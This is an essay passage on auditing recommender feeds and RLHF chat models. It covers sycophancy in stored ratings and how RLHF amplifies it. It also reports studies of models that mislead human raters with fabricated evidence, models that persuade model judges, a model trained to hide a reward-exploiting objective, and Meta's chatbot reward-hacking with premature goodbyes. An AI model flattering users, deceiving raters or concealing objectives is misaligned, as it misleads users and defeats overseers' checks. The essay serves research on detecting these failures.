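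Across all groups, including the controls whose feeds stayed the same, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Engagement did not change significantly, so a company that watched only its usual measures might also have missed the effect on attitudes. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which is some evidence against the idea that a ranker promotes hostility because it draws more clicks.

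A longer experiment suggests that the effect on polarisation is not limited to one week. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankers for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced affective polarisation on average. That average combines Facebook, X and Reddit, so it does not isolate the effect on X. It also measures what better rankers can do rather than what the existing ones did. Such tests are expensive. When the project began, the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that testing one ranker would cost about $50,000.

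### What a chat model offers an auditor

Milli and colleagues needed a baseline, items that outsiders could collect, and a measure of value that the ranker was not mainly trained on. Outsiders can easily collect items from a chat model. An extension could copy a consenting user's conversations, much as the audit's extension copied tweets, and researchers can also send their own prompts. Privacy is a greater obstacle than it was on Twitter, because the audit collected only public tweets, while a conversation with a chat model may contain things the user has told nobody else.

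A baseline is harder to get for a language model. The closest equivalent to the chronological feed is the model before it was trained on human preferences. Developers have this earlier version, but outsiders usually can't use the one behind a commercial product. It also doesn't reflect any choice by the user, whereas the chronological feed is at least based on the accounts the user chose to follow.

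The hardest part is choosing how to measure value. The audit's final question was useful because Twitter trained its ranker mainly on engagement, so the answers could differ from the ranking. If the researchers had counted likes instead, the feed would have looked very successful. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A model trained with RLHF is optimized for approval much as a feed is optimized for engagement, so asking people whether they approve of its answers measures the training target again.

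Take the earlier example, in which a 60% preference for flattery among raters raised the share of flattering answers from half to about 98%. Suppose an auditor now shows new people one answer from each model and asks which they prefer. In half of the pairs, both answers flatter or neither does, so each model wins half the time. In 49%, only the trained model flatters, and it wins 60% of those. In the remaining 1%, only the starting model flatters, and the trained model wins 40%. The trained model's overall share of wins is

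0.50 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 ≈ 0.55

The trained model's answers are no more accurate than they were before training, and people prefer them only because they are more flattering. The auditor would correctly report this preference but might conclude that training had improved the model, and a larger survey would only make the auditor more confident in that conclusion.

Asking users about a chat model's answers is still somewhat useful if the model was trained on paid workers' ratings, because users may reject an answer that impressed a rater. It can't expose a weakness that users and raters share, such as a liking for flattery, and it becomes much less useful once developers train on users' own ratings. If Twitter had ranked its feed mainly by surveys, Milli and colleagues would likewise have learned little from their survey question, and they would have had to rely on their other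 measures, such as which side the remaining attacks targeted. For a chat model, an independent check means finding out whether the answer was true, or what happened to the person who acted on it.

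## Stored ratings that favour agreement

Milli and colleagues could see what Twitter's ranker promoted, but they had no access to the engagement records it was trained on. A chat model's ratings can be easier to examine. In classic RLHF they are stored in a fixed file, so anyone with a copy can check how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user.

### What raters rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether ratings had encouraged such behaviour, the researchers examined hh-rlhf, a set of stored comparisons that Anthropic had used in training the reward model for Claude 2.

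They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ had the value 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here, σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A positive weight α means raters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature when the other features were equal.

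The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so someone reading the comparisons one by one would probably have missed the preference for agreement.

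In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, for example that pi can be expressed as a fraction. For each prompt, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

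Claude 2's reward model scored a reply that agreed with a misconception above one that corrected it without explanation 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the unexplained correction was also much less informative. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were rating replies to somebody else and could not look anything up, so some may have chosen the agreeing reply because they could not tell it was wrong rather than because they enjoyed agreement.

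The evidence that this reward model made Claude 2 more sycophantic is mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so the ratings can't be its only source.

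### When agreement is the right answer

Users are often right, so a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may be rewarding accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before measuring how far the answers agreed with it. They applied this method to hh-rlhf and two other collections.

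| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd-workers, answering as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. The gap varied widely between kinds of claim. In hh-rlhf, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the answer that agreed less with the user.

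These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like to see users flattered. Sharma and colleagues partly allowed for the problem by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but they analysed one dataset and reported one average effect for agreement. Someone who inspected only Community Alignment might have concluded that human ratings carry almost no risk of sycophancy, whereas the moral questions in Chatbot Arena would have been alarming on their own.

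Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers. It matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. Grading errors could still affect a gap as small as 1.5 points, but two other graders found gaps in the same direction. The researchers also caution that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

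Inappropriate agreement can also have causes that an inspector would not find in the stored ratings. In tests of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more often with false claims. They start from the optimal RLHF model, which reweights each starting answer by e^(r/β), with r the reward and β the drift penalty. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

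change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers. The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β) than corrections, and negative if smaller. The formula follows because the share of agreeing answers after training is the average of A × e^(r/β) divided by Z, and subtracting the original share, the average of A, leaves the covariance divided by Z.

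Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user. Each agreeing answer has a reward of 1, each correction has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Agreeing answers then have a weight of e, or about 2.72, and corrections have a weight of 1.

Z = 0.20 × 2.72 + 0.80 × 1 ≈ 1.34

Covariance = 0.20 × 0.80 × (2.72 − 1) ≈ 0.275

Change ≈ 0.275 / 1.34 ≈ 0.20

With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to about 40%. With β at 0.5, it would rise to about 65%. If only 1% of the starting answers agreed, the share would rise to less than 3% with β at 1, because the model would nearly always correct the user, leaving few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

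The formula uses only the starting model and the reward model, so a developer could estimate the direction of the change before training. But comparing average rewards is not always enough. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. But when β is 1, the average of e^r is about 6.4 for agreeing answers and 1.6 for corrections, so training increases agreement. When β is 10, training slightly reduces agreement. An inspector who checked only the averages would approve this reward model, even though strong training (low β) would make the chat model more sycophantic.

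The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a training run that reaches the exact optimum. The version above also treats every answer as either agreeing or correcting, and requires someone to know that the user's claim is false. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the researchers also ran tests. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user suggested or defended something wrong. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others. These results support the direction the theory predicts, though picking among finished answers is simpler than retraining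 a model.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max( 0, β × log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average among corrections, and log is the natural logarithm. In the 20% example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps their share at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the adjustments that stop training from increasing agreement, this one keeps the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. They have not tested it in a full training run. The adjustment also depends on a program that can recognise agreement with a false claim, including agreement by hints or selective framing, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes during training.

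They also suspect that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where users do this, fits the idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the gap to confirm it. If they are right, replacing paid raters with users' thumbs-up clicks would tend to make the feedback more biased towards sycophancy.

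### A known bias that persists

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that reward models can favour agreement, yet new ones still do. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

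Fein and colleagues had the models' weights, so they could try to remove biases inside the models. They compared a reward model's internal activity on examples with and without a feature, such as hedged and direct answers, and treated the average difference as a direction that represents the feature. Subtracting that direction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order. It did not work for sycophancy, where any reduction in agreement with users who were wrong came with drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right.

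Attempts to fix one bias can create another. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers curated their data to prevent this. Several newer models penalise length and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

### Searching without a suspect

Sharma and colleagues suspected sycophancy before they analysed the data, and two of their 23 features directly concerned it. Their analysis would have missed any weakness that nobody thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* by having software propose the features. They describe what raters preferred in seven datasets using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a text's internal representation into separate and often interpretable parts.

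*UNMASK* (2026) ran a similar search on a benchmark of human preferences, without specifying what to look for. It found effects of length and formatting, and a strong link between apologetic refusals and preferred answers to safety questions. Earlier studies had already documented these patterns, so the search seems reliable at finding real biases, but this is weaker evidence that it would find one nobody has described.

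*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in a reward model. For 50 pairs of answers, it suggests reasons why one scored higher and tests them by altering the answers. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reward model and the human rater disagreed about that pair. This filter is sensible for finding errors that the reward model has added, but it is poorly suited to finding exploitation of human feedback. If raters like flattery, the reward model will often agree with them, and the filter will discard those pairs.

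### Auditing a finished model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover such a problem without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique Marks and colleagues introduced makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training to hide something as the assistant may not extend to the user's side of the conversation.

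People can take such a blind test only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, which investigated 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. The agent had ten guesses on each run and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied plain-text openings, without chat formatting, for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompt-based tools, so access to the weights helped the agent less than one might expect. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another audit from 2025 in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

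The agent reliably found models that flattered users in ordinary replies, but it identified models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. This rose to 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations. An investigator can see flattery in almost any answer, but can detect deference only by saying something false and checking how the model responds.

Expectations could mislead the agent as well as help it. One group of models became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In other runs, it had evidence pointing to the right behaviour but went back to asking generic questions.

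These models may be easier to audit than commercial ones, because the researchers deliberately implanted a single behaviour in each. But the agent had no tool for reading the training data, so the results provide little evidence about the main advantage of stored feedback. Sharma and colleagues had both the comparisons and a specific suspicion, so they could trace sycophancy to the raters' choices. They could not use the comparisons to show harm, because these record only which answer a rater chose, not what happened to anyone who relied on it.

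### Could a company inspect its own logs?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. Staff looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the increase did not seem especially alarming.

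Staff found the cause only months later, after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. A search of ChatGPT's traffic showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared stored training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with those words higher. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training by then and had the same habit.

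References to goblins are mostly harmless, and the reward was for a personality, so this did not exploit users. But it shows that a company with complete records can miss a pattern until somebody knows which words to search for. Agreement would be harder to find by searching, because no particular word marks it and it is often appropriate.

A social media company could run a similar search on its engagement logs. It could have a language model label each post for anger or hostility, then check whether those labels predict comments and return visits. Facebook's data scientists did something close to this when they compared angry reactions across types of post.

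Such logs are harder to interpret than stored comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, whereas a feed's log contains only the posts that the ranker chose to show, to the people it chose to show them to. Suppose that argumentative users comment on 6% of posts and everyone else on 1%, whatever the posts contain. If 80% of the views of angry posts come from argumentative users, but only 20% of the views of calm posts do, the log will show these comment rates:

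Angry posts: 0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 1% = 5%

Calm posts: 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1% = 2%

An analyst would see that angry posts got two and a half times as many comments, even though anger had no effect on anyone in this invented case. The log also keeps changing, because each new version of the ranker affects what people see and so what the next version learns from.

The company can get around this by showing posts at random to a small share of users, or by removing one term from the ranking for some users, as Facebook did with its reshare term. Outside researchers can't run these experiments, but researchers at Meta could re-examine Anthropic's comparisons years after Anthropic collected them.

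## Paid raters who approved wrong answers

Stored comparisons show which answers raters preferred, but not how often the raters were mistaken. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this using questions with known answers. They trained language models on rewards based on human judgment and paid people to assess answers the models gave before and after training. The trained models were hardly any better at the tasks, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers.

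### How the experiment worked

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then write an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

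Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. They first trained them to imitate good examples, which produced the starting models, and then applied reinforcement learning. For the passages they tried two reward models, a general one trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's assessments of answers and arguments for questions of this kind. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

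The team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the passage answers. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run tests. Their pay ranged from $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence to $9 for a correct one. The raters assessed both versions of each model on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version wrote an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

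These conditions were better than those under which much real feedback is given, since the team had screened the raters and paid them to be right. But 5,000 tokens is well over 3,000 words, which is too much for most people to read in three minutes, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

### What changed after training

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
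|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Acceptance of wrong answers therefore rose by about 24 percentage points on passages and 18 on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated the rise using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain it. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

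In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll put the model's accuracy with the general reward at about 52% before training and 50% after. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so this model could hardly do the task before or after training.

The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on passages from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most raters made more mistakes after the model was trained (between 71% and 90%, depending on the condition), so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

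Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for being correct and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under the other training. On the passages, this reward did not favour good explanations, and the arguments often left raters unsure. Approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who picked the training with the larger gain in approval would have picked the one that misled people.

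### The model writes the evidence

The passage model made up evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, so raters caught them. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the evidence looked more relevant and the logical errors were subtler. The programming model's code became more tangled after training and had fewer of the common mistakes that raters look for. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. One program passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

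A recommender can promote a persuasive argument for a false claim only if someone has already made it, whereas a language model can write such an argument for any question, including a new one. In the passage task, the model wrote both the answer and most of what the rater had time to consider when judging it. The model had no information about the individual rater, so it had to find arguments that worked on raters in general, and these were enough to get wrong answers approved.

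Feed users also discover some kinds of deception. A viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail sees within seconds that the video is something else and may stop watching, which is why counting watch time helped YouTube. A rater who accepts a false argument moves on to the next question without learning of the mistake, and the reward model is trained on the uncorrected verdict.

### Why approval hides the error

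The approval rate depends on how often the model is right and on how raters treat right and wrong answers:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f is the share of wrong answers that they accept. In an invented case, c is 50%, a is 70% and f is 45%, so approval is 57.5%. If training raises f to 70% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70%. If a and f had stayed the same, the model could have reached 70% approval only by answering every question correctly. Someone who saw only the approval rates could not tell whether the model now answered every question correctly or still got half of them wrong.

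Hiring new raters for the evaluation doesn't solve this if they share the weaknesses of the people whose ratings trained the model, because the training and evaluation scores then rise together. In the programming task, the raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with the training reward and 0.49 with whether the program was correct (1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none). A developer who had two people judge the same programs to check the ratings would have found reasonable agreement, some of it on wrong verdicts.

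Developers often discover bad training by reading a few outputs, but Wen and colleagues point out that the arguments that convinced the raters may convince developers too. The researchers also tried a probe, which looks for signs of a flawed answer in the model's internal activity. This kind of probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

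### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment, but found what they consider major bugs in its code. In the passage task, neither reward model saw the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it. The language model saw only about the first 500 tokens of the passage during training. GPT-4o judged that this was too little to answer the question in about 88% of cases. With so little of the passage, a model can seldom learn to answer correctly, and can mostly improve only its arguments.

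The critics then repeated the training with the general reward. Under the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before it answered, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original drop in accuracy therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

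The critique has gaps too. The critics repeated only one of the three conditions and hired no raters, so they can't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted from the corrected model. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain that model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

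Wen and colleagues replied that the weak rewards were intentional. Real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes, so a reward model without the passage was meant to stand in for them. They also said the training didn't instruct the model to deceive or directly reward it for doing so. This setup is a reasonable model of some supervision, but the paper had presented it as a standard training pipeline and, according to the critics, never mentioned the missing passages.

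Chandna and colleagues dispute the size of the effect and the claim that ordinary training produces it, but not that optimising for human feedback gives models a reason to mislead people. They are probably right about the passage task. The raters did accept more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't invalidate that measurement, but 24 points is a poor estimate of what a competent developer would see. The experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, where the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model has little chance of finding the right one.

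The programming result is also less relevant to current training than it was. Developers now train models on programming and mathematics largely with answers that a computer can check. This is closer to the control condition, where acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. A computer cannot check other work, such as advice or research summaries, in this way, so developers still train models on it mainly with feedback from people or other models.

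### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that these judges can share errors too. The researchers treated the ratings of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and used them to train smaller judges. They then used the smaller judges' scores to train other language models.

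When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, they gave the trained models higher scores as training went on, while the strong model eventually gave them lower ones, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem. When the smaller judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, but the answers were poor. The trained models had learned to write in a way that persuaded the judges without doing what the user had asked. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, one small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger systems.

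The researchers discovered this by reading the answers themselves and seeing what several model judges had missed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, people were fooled. A second judge is an independent check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and using a different or larger model doesn't guarantee that.

Newer models still make such mistakes when nobody has trained an answer to fool them. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of research plans. One plan in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a serious flaw added, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Anthropic's Opus 5 picked the sound plan in both orders of presentation 77.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. That figure understates its ability somewhat, because the researchers had removed the easiest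 pairs and estimate that 14% of the rest are not valid tests. More worrying than the error rate is that models tended to favour flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A model trained against such a judge could presumably learn to make its work look that way.

The choice of judge alone can also change a result. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.6-Luna gave way when a user disputed its answers to 400 questions. Given identical answers, GPT-4o counted 93 items as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 40. The graders had reference answers, but in 11 cases where the assistant had kept to a correct answer, GPT-4o marked it wrong because of its wording or format. Giving the judge more information doesn't always help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 120 episodes and finds that adding the policy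 document made a stronger judge stricter, but no better at telling good work from bad.

Having people supervise the judge is a partial remedy at best. *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on a system that uses language models to assess teaching videos, reports that experts flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the system's assessments and 10% of the correct assessments. The experts changed their own ratings about as often when the system was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%), so some experts noticed a mistake but left their rating unchanged.

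### Judging without an answer key

Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because three to five people had already worked out the answer to each passage question with no time limit, and the people who wrote the programming problems had also written tests for them. A developer can establish correct answers in the same way for a sample of questions and check whether accuracy on the sample rises with approval. This works as long as careful people can find the answers and the sample resembles what users ask.

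For questions that no single person can answer, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking experts what the answer is not. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can say that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has K possible answers and an expert correctly rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. A correct answer from the model is never ruled out, and a wrong one is ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If m is the share of questions on which the expert rules out the model's answer, then

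accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × m

With four options and m at 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, even though nobody knows the answer to any particular question. This estimate is less precise than one made with a full answer key. In this example, the developer would need almost four times as many questions to make it equally reliable.

The expert can rule out an option before reading what the model wrote, so the model's argument doesn't influence that judgment. But the method only works for questions with a fixed list of options. It doesn't work for essays or personal advice, where the raters' impression is often the only score a developer has.

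## Meta AI and Cursor: models trained on live user behaviour

Feeds and classic RLHF differ in both training signal and output, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes exploitation harder to notice. Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each trained a language model on the reactions of people using the live product, as OpenAI also did with thumbs-up clicks. These models combine a feed's kind of signal with a chat model's kind of output. Staff at Meta and Cursor found that this training had produced exploits and published accounts of them.

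### A reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta describe how they turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both leave hearts and return to it. We also can't infer much about typical users from it, because 10 points is a hundred times the average heart rate.

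The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of which had hearts. Instead of comparing two answers, this model takes a single reply and the conversation before it, and estimates the probability p that the user will leave a heart. Training minimises the average of

loss = −[ h × log(p) + (1 − h) × log(1 − p) ]

where h is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. The loss is small when p is close to h. Someone who reads a correct answer, uses it and closes the app leaves h at 0, and so does someone who got nonsense. The finished reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

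It predicted hearts well, though. The team scored ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those models on them. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would make users less satisfied, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the model apparently lost no helpfulness reward for adding a needless goodbye when replying to a prompt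 from the hearts set.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

The team randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
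| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The training improved the target metric. The 28% rise is well supported, but the smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may send many.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These figures come from a reward model's scores on a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show that users found the replies less helpful. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which means that, for a typical pair of answers, raters would prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version,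 the figure is about 52%. By this measure, helpfulness did fall, but by less than "16%" suggests.

The team found the exploit by reading replies. Both trained versions had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and they tended to close conversations. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

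Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, meaning a higher score without the quality it was supposed to measure, only in the aggressive version. They decided the moderate version showed none because it didn't repeat its goodbyes, even though its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. But their examples comparing the moderate version with the baseline include a greeting that gets a farewell in reply. Readers of the same transcripts could reasonably disagree about when a friendlier style becomes an exploit.

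At the rates in the table, a million replies from the aggressive version would contain about 20,800 more goodbyes than a million from the baseline, and would receive 280 more hearts. That is 74 extra goodbyes for each extra heart, and some of the hearts were probably for the warmer tone. The metric didn't reflect the extra goodbyes because it counted only the few replies that users liked enough to react to.

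### Why goodbyes earned hearts

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, when the latest reply is likely to be a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The heart may have been thanks for help given several messages earlier, but the reward model learned to score the farewell highly. After training, the language model said goodbye in conversations that the user had not finished.

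If the reward model is the problem, one fix would be to train directly on the hearts. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that direct user feedback lowers the risk of reward hacking because it reflects what users really prefer. In its live test, direct feedback raised time spent in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for a reward model. But this doesn't show that users were exploited less, since exploitation could also raise app time.

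Meta's figures suggest that the reward model predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the confidence intervals for the actual rise in hearts. The larger problem was that hearts were a poor measure of a good reply. Direct feedback might still have discouraged the goodbyes if users rarely gave hearts to premature farewells. The live test can't show whether it would have, because it didn't separate hearts for farewells from hearts for cheerfulness.

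Clicks pose a similar risk when a language model writes what people click on. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications promoting videos. Notifications that mention a celebrity or a specific number get many more clicks, so its developers feared that reinforcement learning would teach the model to add such details even when the video didn't support them. They have postponed using reinforcement learning.

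### The limits of reading transcripts

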